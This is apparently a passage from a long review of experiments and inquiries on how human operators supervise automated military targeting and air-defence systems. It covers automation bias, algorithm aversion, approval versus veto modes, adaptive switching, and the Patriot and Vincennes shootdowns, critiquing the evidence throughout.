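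Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. If weapon operators behave the same way, wrong recommendations to attack will mislead them less often than wrong recommendations to hold fire. The robot's appearance had little effect. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than a projected one, and participants deferred to a talking humanoid in 68% of disagreements and to a box that displayed text in 65%.

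The robot's advice was random, so any change of mind was due to its apparent authority and to participants' own doubts. The experiments show that people can fail to recognise worthless advice over 12 trials without feedback, even when the adviser has introduced itself as fallible. Participants did have some reason to trust the robot, because it also claimed to be programmed to process such images and, in the first experiment, agreed with them in the practice trial. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9.

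Random advice can't show whether people would trust a competent system too much. Suppose the students in the first experiment had worked with an aid that was right 85% of the time, with mistakes independent of theirs. If they had given up right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did with the random robot, their accuracy would have risen from 72% to about 83%, whereas the robot's advice lowered it. To test whether operators trust an aid appropriately, an experimenter has to vary its accuracy, perhaps between 50%, 75% and 95%, and see whether their reliance changes with it.

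Once the marks had disappeared, participants also had nothing to check the robot's recommendation against except their memory of an image shown for two-thirds of a second. An air-defence operator who has time to look up a transponder code is in a better position.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, the West Point study, participants did have evidence to check, because they could compare each aircraft's wings and tail with a guide. They practiced on five aircraft with feedback, then judged ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. For most of these ten, they received advice from an AI or a human analyst between their first and final answers. The researchers randomized whether this advice was right. They looked for automation bias only in the five easier rounds, where all three features were at least partly visible.

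| Easier rounds with AI advice | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Modelled rate of following, when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all analysed trials, including those with correct advice, where this mistake was impossible. In trials with wrong advice, the rates estimated from the researchers' statistical model were 8.3% for cadets (95% interval 4.4–12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0–21.3%). These rates are better for predicting how often supervisors will follow a wrong recommendation.

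Even these figures include trials in which the wrong advice matched a participant's wrong first answer, so there was nothing to change. If participants' first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, cadets gave up about 11% of the right answers that the AI contradicted, and members of the public about 35%. These estimates are rough because the scored rounds, unlike the practice rounds, had a time limit and partly hidden features.

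The finding that both groups rejected right advice about 45% of the time is probably wrong. The paper says it counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets judged five aircraft each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, which should produce about 524 AI-advised trials. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to count nearly all of them. The public's total is also close to the number of all AI-advised trials expected for that group. About half of the cadets' trials would have contained right advice, so the 229 reported rejections would be almost 90% of those. That rate is implausible because cadets identified three-quarters of practice aircraft correctly, so their first answers would usually have matched right advice. The count therefore seems to include people who kept a right answer that the AI had confirmed, and it can't support the paper's conclusion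 that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias.

The researchers suggest that the cadets' training in decision-making and AI may explain why they followed wrong advice less often, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The two groups differed in several other ways:

- In practice, with no time limit and nothing hidden, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%. With two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing. Someone who can't tell the wing shapes apart has no evidence against a wrong recommendation.
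- The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after three years in which people had gained much more experience with AI tools.
- The cadets were all at one American academy, where 236 of the 529 invited took part for a small course bonus. The public sample came from nine countries.

The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, which is some evidence against an explanation based on skill alone. But the practice score is a rough measure of skill because it came from only five aircraft, so the adjustment probably removed only part of skill's effect. No statistical adjustment could separate the effect of the test date from differences between the groups, since every cadet took part in 2025 and every civilian in 2022. A stronger test would be to train civilians until they also scored 77% and run both groups in the same month.

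The 702 members of the public came from a survey of 9,000 adults reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), so the two papers are not independent evidence. The survey used the same aircraft task. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as algorithm aversion among novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and better judgment among those who know more.

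The data don't fully support that interpretation, because changing an answer is a mistake only if the first answer was right, and these rates combine good changes with bad ones. The survey's evidence on accuracy is more relevant. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Experience may therefore help people decide when to follow the AI's advice, although people with more of it probably differed in other ways too.

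### When people disregard the aid

*Algorithm aversion*, the rejection of correct automated advice, can do as much harm as automation bias. Operators who distrust good software will withhold approval from legitimate attacks or veto them, and enemy aircraft will get through. People gave good aids too little weight in the laboratory tasks with rectangles and coloured dots, and they paid little attention to the software in several military experiments.

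In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested Australian officer cadets acting as gunners with a remote weapon. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a person took out either a weapon or a harmless object (a camera or a phone), and could shoot or hold fire. To imitate software that identifies objects, the screen showed a correct label, a wrong label or no label. The labels made no difference in the first round, which had 54 participants. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear, so they darkened and blurred it for a second round with 27 new participants.

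Labels again had no significant effect. In the clear clips, cadets decided correctly 78.6% of the time with right labels, 78.2% with none and 75.9% with wrong ones. In the blurred clips, they did slightly better with wrong labels than with right ones (72.2% against 69.4%). In the paper, these figures are for the clips with rifles and cameras, but they average exactly to the overall rates of 77.6% and 69.4%, so they probably cover all the clips.

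These results don't establish that labels are harmless. If each kind of label appeared in a third of the clear clips, the advantage of right labels over wrong ones could be anywhere from about −5 to +11 percentage points. The cadets also had good reason to ignore the labels, because half of those on screen were wrong. Many reported that they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. That was sensible in this experiment, but it would be harmful if the labels were right 95% of the time. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest using 80% reliability in future experiments.

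The most serious mistake was shooting people who held cameras, and correct labels did not measurably reduce it. In the researchers' model of the clear clips, cadets decided correctly 94% of the time when a person in military clothing produced a rifle, but only 32% of the time when the person produced an oddly shaped camera. They shot about two-thirds of the people holding cameras. The researchers nevertheless conclude that participants hesitated to fire, because participants were right in 96.1% of cases when they should have held fire and 68.9% when they should have shot. Those percentages make more sense if they mean that 96.1% of decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of decisions to shoot were correct. On that reading, the cadets fired in about two-thirds of the clips, although only half of the clips showed a weapon.

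In the class-project pilot study by Camacho and colleagues, participants engaged correctly about equally often whether a human, a robot or a computer voice advised them. The civilian students mostly fired without listening, and only one waited for a full command when uncertain, whereas soldiers and officer cadets listened to the full commands. In one scenario, the technology told participants to fire a heavy machine gun at enemies close to friendly troops, and those with training recognised that they should not. The researchers don't report how often participants obeyed wrong commands, so the study can't provide a rate of automation bias. The robot also misheard its cues in 96 of 252 missions, which may have affected how frustrating participants found it.

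The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, especially when many civilians were at risk. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. The experiment measured willingness to approve rather than accuracy. Participants' extra caution about the system would be an advantage if its recommendations were worse than the officers', but it would be algorithm aversion if they were equally good.

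The results of these experiments seem to conflict on whether people trust machines too much, but differences in the conditions may explain this. People deferred most often when they had to rely on a fading memory and could not find out that the adviser was useless, and least often when they had 20 seconds of video and could see the labels fail. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, too, people changed their answers slightly more often when the aircraft was harder to identify, and less often if they had done well in practice. An operator who can see the evidence clearly and knows how to read it is therefore probably the best protection against a wrong recommendation, under either approval or veto.

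### Testing the remedies

A useful remedy must make operators reject more wrong recommendations without rejecting many more right ones. Suppose the software makes 36 right and 4 wrong recommendations, and operators accept 34 of the right ones and 3 of the wrong ones. After a stern warning about AI errors, they accept only 1 of the wrong ones but also only 26 of the right ones. The warning prevents two mistakes but causes eight. A study that included only wrong recommendations would measure the improvement but not the new mistakes, so the warning would look like a success.

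An operator who must answer before seeing the advice has to look at the evidence. Participants in both the robot and aircraft experiments answered first, but many still gave up correct answers after seeing the advice, so deciding first is not enough on its own. Because neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, they can't show how much deciding first helps. The robot researchers cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that forced people to think analytically reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals.

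For the air-defence battery, requiring operators to decide before they see the recommendation also uses up review time. An operator with ten seconds per aircraft may not have time for a first answer, a recommendation and a second answer. Under veto, operators would have to respond to every flagged aircraft, which would remove most of the veto's saving in effort. A less demanding version would require a first answer only for aircraft near a protected area or civil corridor, where mistakes do the most harm. A simple test would randomly assign operators to see the recommendation either immediately or after answering.

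Software can display a confidence level for each recommendation so that operators know which ones to check. The aircraft experiments tested a cruder signal by telling participants that the adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser was well tested, but the statement made almost no difference to the comparable civilians. In the full survey of 9,000 people, describing the adviser as well tested raised the rate of changed answers by less than two percentage points.

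The cadets' response was reasonable, but it couldn't have improved their accuracy, because the researchers randomised right and wrong advice for both kinds of adviser. Bartlett and McCarley attached a confidence rating to each verdict of a good aid and found no detectable benefit. Displaying confidence could also make the worst errors harder to catch. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* points out that a usually reliable system may still report high confidence in a case unlike its training data. If the system labels an airliner of an unfamiliar type "hostile, 97%", the supervisor is less likely to make the check that would have saved the airliner.

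A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that the most effective designs encourage people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. This suggests the screen should lead operators to evidence they can judge for themselves. An explanation such as "hostile because of speed and heading" invites agreement, whereas showing the aircraft's track beside its transponder code and flight plan lets the operator notice a contradiction. Experiments should also measure the quality of decisions, because the extra detail in the Carnegie result changed how willing people were to approve strikes, which may or may not have made their decisions better.

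Operators could practise with planted software errors to learn what each kind looks like. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for some form of training, partly to reduce automation bias. But none of the experiments above compared people who had practised on software errors with people who had not. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from military education in general, though there are doubts about that comparison.

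Participants in the Australian experiment saw errors and became suspicious of every label instead of learning which ones to suspect. Error training could have the same effect, so it should include many correct recommendations and immediate feedback to help trainees learn what distinguishes the bad ones. A fair test would give a second group the same amount of practice without software errors, then measure how both groups respond to right and wrong recommendations, including a kind of error neither has seen before.

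Accountability might make operators check more carefully, because they expect to justify their decisions. It might also make them follow the software more closely, because they can blame it for mistakes. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues use the term "moral buffering" for deferring to a system partly to avoid guilt, but their experiment didn't test it. In the robot experiments, the researchers showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and participants reported taking the task seriously. They still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed, so knowing that a mistake could kill civilians did not stop them from following bad advice.

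That is weaker than real accountability, because nobody had to explain a decision afterwards. An experimenter could tell half of the operators that an officer will review a random sample of their decisions. The review should cover both accepted and rejected recommendations, because operators who have to explain only their disagreements with the software will learn to agree with it.

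## Changing the level of supervision during a mission

In most of the experiments described so far, operators kept one supervision mode for a whole mission. A real battery crew might watch an empty sky for three hours and then face ten aircraft in two minutes. An operator who must approve each attack may review the aircraft too slowly and let enemies through, while one who can only veto may be too inattentive after three empty hours to stop the first wrong attack. *Adaptive supervision* changes the mode during the mission, for instance by requiring approval while traffic is light and allowing only a veto while it is heavy.

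De Greef and Arciszewski trace the idea to W. B. Rouse, who proposed in 1988 that automation should help people only when their performance needs support. They add that it should do less when the workload falls, because people become less attentive when they have too little to do.

The argument is stronger for busy periods than for quiet ones. An approval requirement gives the operator work only when the software flags an aircraft, so when nothing is flagged it is no more engaging than a veto. Keeping the operator alert would take other work, such as identifying harmless traffic by hand. De Greef and Arciszewski's naval system can assign such work, because it divides the aircraft and ships on the screen between crew and software and can hand some back to the crew.

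### Who makes the switch

Researchers call automation *adaptive* when the system changes the mode and *adaptable* when the operator changes it. An operator who chooses the mode probably knows which one is active, but choosing takes effort. De Greef and Arciszewski expect an overloaded operator to neglect the extra task of switching.

Ruff and Calhoun describe an experiment in which participants supervised several simulated drones. When participants set the level of automation for analysing images themselves, they were slightly better at noticing changes elsewhere on the screen, but took slightly longer over the images, than when it was set for them. Highly extraverted participants tended to choose the highest level, which gave them a veto, and less extraverted ones chose a level that required their consent.

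That last result makes it harder to interpret any experiment in which operators choose when to switch supervision levels. If operators make more mistakes under veto, the cause may be the veto itself, the kind of person who chooses it, or the heavy traffic that prompted the choice. The only way to avoid this problem is to randomly assign operators to have the choice or not, and then compare whole missions.

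### What can trigger a switch

The simplest trigger is the number of pending decisions. If a review takes 12 seconds and every window closes in 100 seconds, an operator can review eight aircraft in time, so the system could switch when a ninth appears. De Greef and Arciszewski also count the ambiguous and hostile tracks, which take more thought. In their test, 18 students reported a higher workload as the number of tracks rose from 9 to 19 to 34, but the number of hostile tracks rose too, so the test can't separate the two effects. Counting pending decisions would also fail to detect an operator who approves everything without reading it, because that operator never has a backlog.

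Recent performance is a more direct sign of trouble, but a few decisions give a poor estimate of it. Suppose an aid switches on when a participant notices fewer than two of four changes on a map. Someone who notices 60% of changes in the long run would still trigger it 18% of the time, and someone who notices only 30% would fail to trigger it 35% of the time. Nobody knows the right answers during a real mission, so De Greef and Arciszewski measure how often the crew's assessment of the situation differs from the software's, and how quickly the crew responds to those differences. An operator who notices the software's mistakes will also disagree with it often, so this trigger could shift authority to the software when it is wrong.

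Physiological signals include heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen at the front of the brain, which a light sensor on the forehead can measure. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) uses such a sensor to adjust the guidance pilots receive in a simulated cockpit. However, the body takes time to react to a heavy workload, and the signals may indicate great effort in someone who is performing well.

Operators' own reports of their workload are also unreliable. When eight Dutch naval officers worked through harder scenarios, they responded more slowly and left more of the software's alerts unanswered, but their workload ratings did not rise. De Greef and Arciszewski think the officers kept their effort at a comfortable level by neglecting less important tracks. One officer admitted that "his workload should have been five for much of the time", where five is the top of the scale.

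A system can also switch at a critical event, such as an unidentified aircraft crossing a set distance from the ship. The system doesn't have to estimate the operator's state, but designers have to foresee the event, and the switch happens even if the operator is coping. Such a switch can also turn approval into a veto in effect. If the software may attack any flagged aircraft that still has no answer 20 seconds before the window closes, an operator who does nothing allows the attack, just as under a veto.

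Finally, the software can act alone unless its confidence is low, in which case it refers the decision to a person. This fails when the software is wrong but its confidence is high. Software that identifies a bomber with 99% confidence would also act alone even if there were a hospital below. Because each trigger has its own weakness, de Greef and Arciszewski recommend combining several.

### Choosing which objects a person reviews

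*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* combines the software's uncertainty with the operator's workload. For each object on a radar screen, the software either decides for itself whether the object is hostile or refers it to the operator. The rule works as follows:

1. The software estimates *p*, the probability that the object is hostile, and calculates the expected cost of deciding alone. This is the smaller of *p* × the cost of missing a hostile object and (1 − *p*) × the cost of calling a harmless one hostile.
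2. It calculates the expected cost of a referral from the operator's hit and false-alarm rates, which get worse as the number of referred objects rises.
3. It subtracts the second cost from the first. The result is the *referral index*, the amount that asking the operator would save.
4. For each possible number of referrals, it picks the objects with the highest indices and adds up the savings. It then uses the number with the largest total.

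The researchers prove that this minimises the expected cost if the operator's evidence is independent of the software's and the estimated rates are correct.

Suppose the air-defence battery faces six aircraft, and the penalty is 12 points for a missed engagement and 8 for a wrongful one, as in the study. An operator who reviews up to four aircraft attacks 90% of the hostile ones and 5% of the non-hostile ones. With six to review, the operator has to rush, and the rates become 65% and 25%.

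| Aircraft | Chance it is hostile | Software alone would | Expected cost of software alone | Index, up to four referred | Index, all six referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | Hold fire | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.5 |
| B | 20% | Hold fire | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| C | 35% | Hold fire | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| D | 60% | Attack | 3.2 | 2.3 | −0.1 |
| E | 80% | Attack | 1.6 | 0.6 | −2.2 |
| F | 95% | Attack | 0.4 | −0.8 | −3.7 |

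Compared with leaving everything to the software, referring B, C, D and E to the operator saves 8.2 points, but referring all six makes the result 6.1 points worse. Referring five saves only 3.0 points if the operator's rates are halfway between those for four and six.

Six more aircraft then arrive with the same probabilities. The operator can still review only four properly, so the rule refers both aircraft of type C and both of type D. The software decides about the rest and attacks both of type E. When the operator reviewed the first aircraft of type E, the chance of wrongly attacking it was 1% (20% × 5%). Without review, the chance is 20% for each of the two.

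The penalties determine which aircraft the operator sees. If the penalty for a wrongful engagement were 120 points instead of 8, only E, F and D would be worth referring, in that order, because the operator would mainly be useful for confirming probable enemies. Commanders would have to approve the penalties before the mission, since they can't discuss them during an attack.

### What the referral experiments found

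The first experiment estimated how operators' accuracy changes with load, meaning the number of objects they had to label. Participants clicked on objects to see details such as speed and altitude, then followed a printed decision tree to label each one hostile or non-hostile. Anyone who followed the tree perfectly would label 87% of hostile objects and 4.6% of the others as hostile. The researchers kept data from 18 participants, who each completed six rounds at each load of 6, 9, 12 and 15 objects, for a total of 24. They interpolated the rates for the loads in between.

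The second experiment had 15 new participants, 14 of whom provided valid data. The researchers generated 12 batches of 30 objects and divided each batch between person and software under two policies. The "blind" policy always referred seven randomly chosen objects. The other policy used the referral index and rarely referred more than nine. The software followed a simpler tree, with a hit rate of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 18%. Total costs were significantly lower with the referral index (t = 25.6 with 13 degrees of freedom, p below 0.00000000001).

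That p-value is very small for a study of 14 people, but it is a poor measure of how large the saving was, and the paper gives no average for it. A t of 25.6 means the difference was nearly seven times its standard deviation between participants. People rarely behave so uniformly. The likely reason is that the software decided about 23 of every 30 objects and, if all participants worked on the same 12 batches, as the description suggests, its mistakes affected everyone's score equally. The result may therefore hold for other people, but 12 batches are weak evidence about other sets of objects.

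The paper also reports a "worst-case" test (t = 5.0). As printed, the test adds a standard deviation to the blind policy's cost and subtracts a standard deviation from the other policy's. This widens the gap between them, but a worst case should narrow it, so either the signs in the description are reversed or the test is not a worst case.

The second experiment hardly tested overload. At about 12 seconds per object, seven to nine objects take 84 to 108 of the 120 seconds available. The experiment therefore shows that referring doubtful objects is better than referring random ones, but not that changing the number of referrals helps. In the researchers' own simulations, a policy that chose the objects by index but kept their number constant did almost as well as the fully flexible one, and both were clearly better than the blind policy. Keeping the number constant would also spare the operator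 sudden changes in workload.

Dropping the slowest ten people from the first experiment probably made the estimated rates at high loads too favourable, so software that relied on them could send an average newcomer too much work. The participants also rested between rounds, whereas *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models how a person's performance deteriorates as work accumulates. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the penalty for a referral depend on how busy the experts already are. Software that refers decisions to a weapon crew would need to account for both fatigue and current workload.

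Neither policy amounts to approval or veto. Operators decided the referred objects without seeing the software's opinion, and nobody supervised the others.

### Earlier adaptive systems

The US Air Force began building a test system for adaptive supervision about twenty years ago. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) defined several levels of automation for each of four tasks: assigning drones, planning routes, analysing images and controlling weapons. In the adaptive experiments that Ruff and Calhoun review, only the automation level for image analysis changed, rising when participants did badly across five tasks and falling when they did well.

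Changing the level of automation during the mission improved performance compared with a fixed level, but the level tended to rise and stay high. More automation improved participants' scores, but not by enough to meet the standard for stepping down, so they stayed at a level where complacency was more likely. When the researchers made it easier to step down than up, participants spent more time at lower levels and were still faster and more accurate on the images than with a fixed level.

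Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, had 16 people supervise a drone and a ground robot while answering radio messages and watching a map for symbols that moved. Halfway through each five-minute mission, software could take over identifying the drone's targets. It always did so in the static condition, but in the adaptive condition it did so only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four changes on the map. After that point, participants noticed 57.8% of changes in the adaptive condition and 42.9% in the static one. They also rated their workload lower in the adaptive condition, at 24 out of 100 compared with 33.

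The adaptive trigger is unlikely to explain this 15-point advantage. The aid switched on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, including all those at high load, and at the same point as in the static missions. Excluding the participants who did not receive it did not change the results. Most participants therefore got the same help at the same time in both conditions, so the advantage may instead be due to chance or a difference between missions.

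At about the same time, Dutch researchers Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft (2009) described a ship's combat system in *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*. Users set lower and upper limits on the software's authority in advance. The paper noted that the literature contained no example of adaptive automation in real operational use. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* reports a test with eight naval officers in a realistic simulator. Efficiency was 60% higher overall than with a non-adaptive version of the system, and 65% higher in the more complicated scenarios. The gain may have come from the additional automation rather than from its timing. Testing a version with the extra automation switched on throughout would have separated the two effects.

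### The STAR-SKY testbed

*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes STAR-SKY, a newer flight simulator for such experiments. The participant flies a Rafale fighter, attacks ground targets, refuels in the air, and avoids missiles and no-fly zones. Sensors record heart rate, breathing and brain oxygenation. The pilot study compared flying without assistance, flying with an autopilot that the participant could activate, and a "dynamic" condition in which an AI recommended that it take over altitude and heading, and the participant accepted or refused.

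| | No assistance | Autopilot | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance score | 64.4% | 81.3% | 88.8% |
| Missed strikes | 33.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Workload (out of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness (out of 5) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

The data are much too weak to support Paul and colleagues' conclusion that dynamic allocation improves performance and reduces mental load. The paper gives neither the number of participants nor any significance test. The averages would fit four pilots who each flew every condition twice, with three targets per flight. In that case, the missed strikes were 8, 3 and 2 out of 24, with one fewer miss in the dynamic condition than with the autopilot.

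Practice is an obvious alternative explanation. Participants flew the conditions in the order shown in the table and then repeated the sequence. The mission was always the same except for small changes, such as new map coordinates and call signs. The dynamic condition came after the other two each time, although rotating the order would have been easy.

The AI also took over flying but not the decision to attack, so the pilot results are not direct evidence about approval or veto. But Paul and colleagues write that the full design may let the AI bypass the human's choice of action and take direct control in time-sensitive situations. An experiment on that feature should count both attacks on the wrong targets and missed strikes.

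### The right comparison groups

No published experiment appears to have switched an attack decision between human approval and human veto and counted the wrongful engagements. A convincing experiment would need at least four groups: fixed approval, fixed veto, adaptive switching, and a control group that gets the same switches at times unrelated to the operator's workload.

Without the control group, any benefit might come from the change itself, which could make a bored operator more alert. The Air Force researchers suspected that this had affected their own results. In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) changed the level of automation according to performance in one group and elapsed time in another. Performance did not differ significantly across the 24 participants, but the study was too small to rule out a difference.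 The performance-based group also had significantly more changes of level. The researchers recommended a *yoked* design, in which each control participant receives the same switches as a partner in the adaptive group.

In a yoked design, the control participant should fly a version of the mission in which the same aircraft arrive in a different order and the busy periods fall at different times. If both partners fly the same version, their busy periods will match, and the switches copied from the adaptive partner will still coincide with heavy traffic.

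Suppose the four groups handle these shares of aircraft correctly: 84% under fixed approval, 86% under fixed veto, 87% with unrelated switches and 90% with adaptive switching. Adaptive switching is four points better than the best fixed mode, but only three of those points come from its timing. If the group with unrelated switches had also reached 90%, the trigger and its sensors would not have improved accuracy.

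Analysts should compare whole missions or matched busy periods, not the time adaptive operators spent under approval with the time they spent under veto. These operators are under veto when traffic is heavy, so they will probably make more mistakes in that mode even if veto helps them. Studies should also report the number of switches and the share of aircraft that arrived under each mode, because an adaptive system that spends 95% of a mission in veto is close to a fixed veto system.

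### Losing track of the mode

*FleetScape* (2026), which presents an interface for supervising drone fleets, counts control transitions among the most mentally demanding events in that work. Operators who have been out of the loop may be slow to step in and may make the mode errors described earlier. Ruff and Calhoun warn that frequent small adjustments to the level of automation could confuse operators enough to cancel the benefit of lower workload.

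A switch from approval to veto is especially dangerous for aircraft already under review. Suppose an operator working under approval recognises an airliner and moves on without pressing anything, because the battery won't fire without approval. The queue then grows and the system switches to veto. If the new rule also applies to that airliner, the battery will shoot it down even though the operator identified it correctly.

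Designers can prevent this by applying the new mode only to aircraft whose review windows open after the change. For a minute or two, the screen will show some aircraft that the system attacks only if the operator approves and others that it attacks unless the operator vetoes, so each one needs a label, such as "holds fire unless you approve". Requiring an explicit "do not attack" would also protect the airliner, but it would add a button press.

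Setting the threshold for changing to veto well above the threshold for changing back to approval reduces the number of switches. If the system changes to veto at nine pending aircraft and back to approval at eight, the mode will change repeatedly when the queue hovers around that length. If it changes back only at four, the operator works under one rule for longer. The experimenter should report mistakes in the first 30 seconds after each switch separately. After the mission, the experimenter should replay some of those moments and ask the operator which rule they thought was in force.

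### Relaxing supervision under pressure

The main objection to adaptive supervision is that it drops the approval requirement when the operator has the least time to check. The software may also make the most errors at that moment, because a crowded sky may be unlike its training data.

Defenders can reply that an overloaded operator doesn't supervise properly under approval either, and that some of the aircraft nobody reviews are enemies. Which consideration should take priority depends on the mix of true and false flags in the queue. Under the rule from the worked example with 100 objects, approval is preferable only if the harm of a wrongful engagement, divided by the harm of a missed one, exceeds the ratio of true to false flags.

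A commander might consider a wrongful engagement five times as bad as a missed one. In a missile raid, 18 of 20 flags might be correct. The ratio of correct to wrong flags is then 9, which is above five and so favours veto. If a storm has diverted civil traffic through the sector, perhaps 4 of 20 are correct, a ratio of 0.25, which strongly favours approval. A trigger based only on the number of flags would switch to veto in both cases.

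Arciszewski and colleagues propose setting limits in advance, which answers part of the objection. A commander could let the system switch to veto for objects that fly like missiles but never for anything that might have people aboard, and accept that some enemy aircraft will get through. How well this works depends on how reliably the software can tell the two classes apart. A commander could also keep approval in force and relieve the operator of other work, such as sending radio warnings. An experiment could add this as a fifth condition, since it might achieve much of the gain without changing the default.

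*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that direct human control sacrifices the speed that makes military AI useful, and that people should command the mission while machines carry it out. This would move people further from decisions about individual attacks. However, an operator with a few seconds to check an airliner's transponder code can take account of a radio failure during the mission, which limits set beforehand can't do.

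Experimenters can test the objection by planting the same software errors in the busy periods of every condition and comparing wrongful engagements in those periods. An average over the whole mission could hide a high error rate in busy periods. If operators in the adaptive condition wrongly attack 1% of non-targets in quiet periods and 10% in busy ones, and a tenth of non-targets arrive in busy periods, the mission average is only 1.9%.

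## Applying laboratory results to real operations

None of the experiments described so far assigned some trained weapon crews to approval and others to veto for full-length watches. Most participants were students, cadets or members of the public, most missions were short, and no lives were at stake. A commander who wants to use the results has to judge whether each of these differences from real operations would widen, narrow or reverse the gap between the two modes. Some of the best evidence comes from official inquiries into real shootdowns.

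### Patriot in 2003 and USS Vincennes in 1988

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the board of inquiry findings that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot computer had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic identification request. The Patriot crew, who had about one minute to decide, thought they were the target and fired.

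The Patriot battery's supervision mode was closest to human approval, because the crew had to decide to launch. The inquiry says the battery was operating "autonomously", but this means that it lacked the communications equipment for a full link to headquarters. The crew agreed with the software, so the approval step didn't protect the Tornado. According to the board, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew's training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The board also thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. The default of holding fire could therefore have saved the Tornado only if the crew had hesitated.

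On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the battery was set to fire automatically, with its launchers on standby. When an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, the battery fired, although nobody had meant to order an attack. As under human veto, the system would attack unless someone stopped it, but the crew had almost no time to do so and did not realise they needed to.

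In 2005, the US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed how the Patriot missile system had performed in the 2003 Iraq war. It found that the operating procedures were largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack, but the war involved nine engagements of ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

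The Vincennes case went wrong in the opposite way, because the crew disregarded correct information from the system. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat. Recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system showed an airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members had told the captain that it was descending and had sent a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The inquiry suggested that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role.

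Aegis displayed the data, but people identified the aircraft and the captain authorised the shot, so this was closest to manual control. The software made no recommendation to approve or veto. Even if it had recommended leaving the airliner alone, a captain could still have attacked under either mode in the earlier specification, so choosing between approval and veto does not prevent this kind of error.

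Inquiries can reveal causes that experimenters would struggle to reproduce, such as years of training to trust a system, equipment that hasn't arrived, or a crew's belief that a missile is about to hit them. They can't show how often such failures happen. Investigators rarely study cases where an operator rejected a wrong recommendation, so a collection of inquiries would make any form of supervision look bad. Also, no comparison crew faced the same Tornado under a different mode.

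### Skill, boredom and rare errors

Trained crews can probably review more flags than students in the same time, which would make the results of approval and veto more alike. In the worked example with 100 objects, if crews reviewed 95% of flags instead of 70%, veto would lead to 0.4 more wrongful engagements than approval instead of 2.4, and 0.9 fewer missed engagements instead of 5.4. But commanders may give better crews more to supervise, which would increase the differences again. Training can also reduce the share of errors that crews catch in both modes if it teaches them to trust the software. The West Point comparison between cadets and civilians can't isolate the effect of training because the two groups differed in too many other ways.

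An experimenter could run a few serving crews through the students' missions, then through missions busy enough that the crews review the same share of flags as the students did. If the difference in accuracy between approval and veto in the busier missions matches the students' difference, students are a reasonable substitute for crews as long as the load is adjusted.

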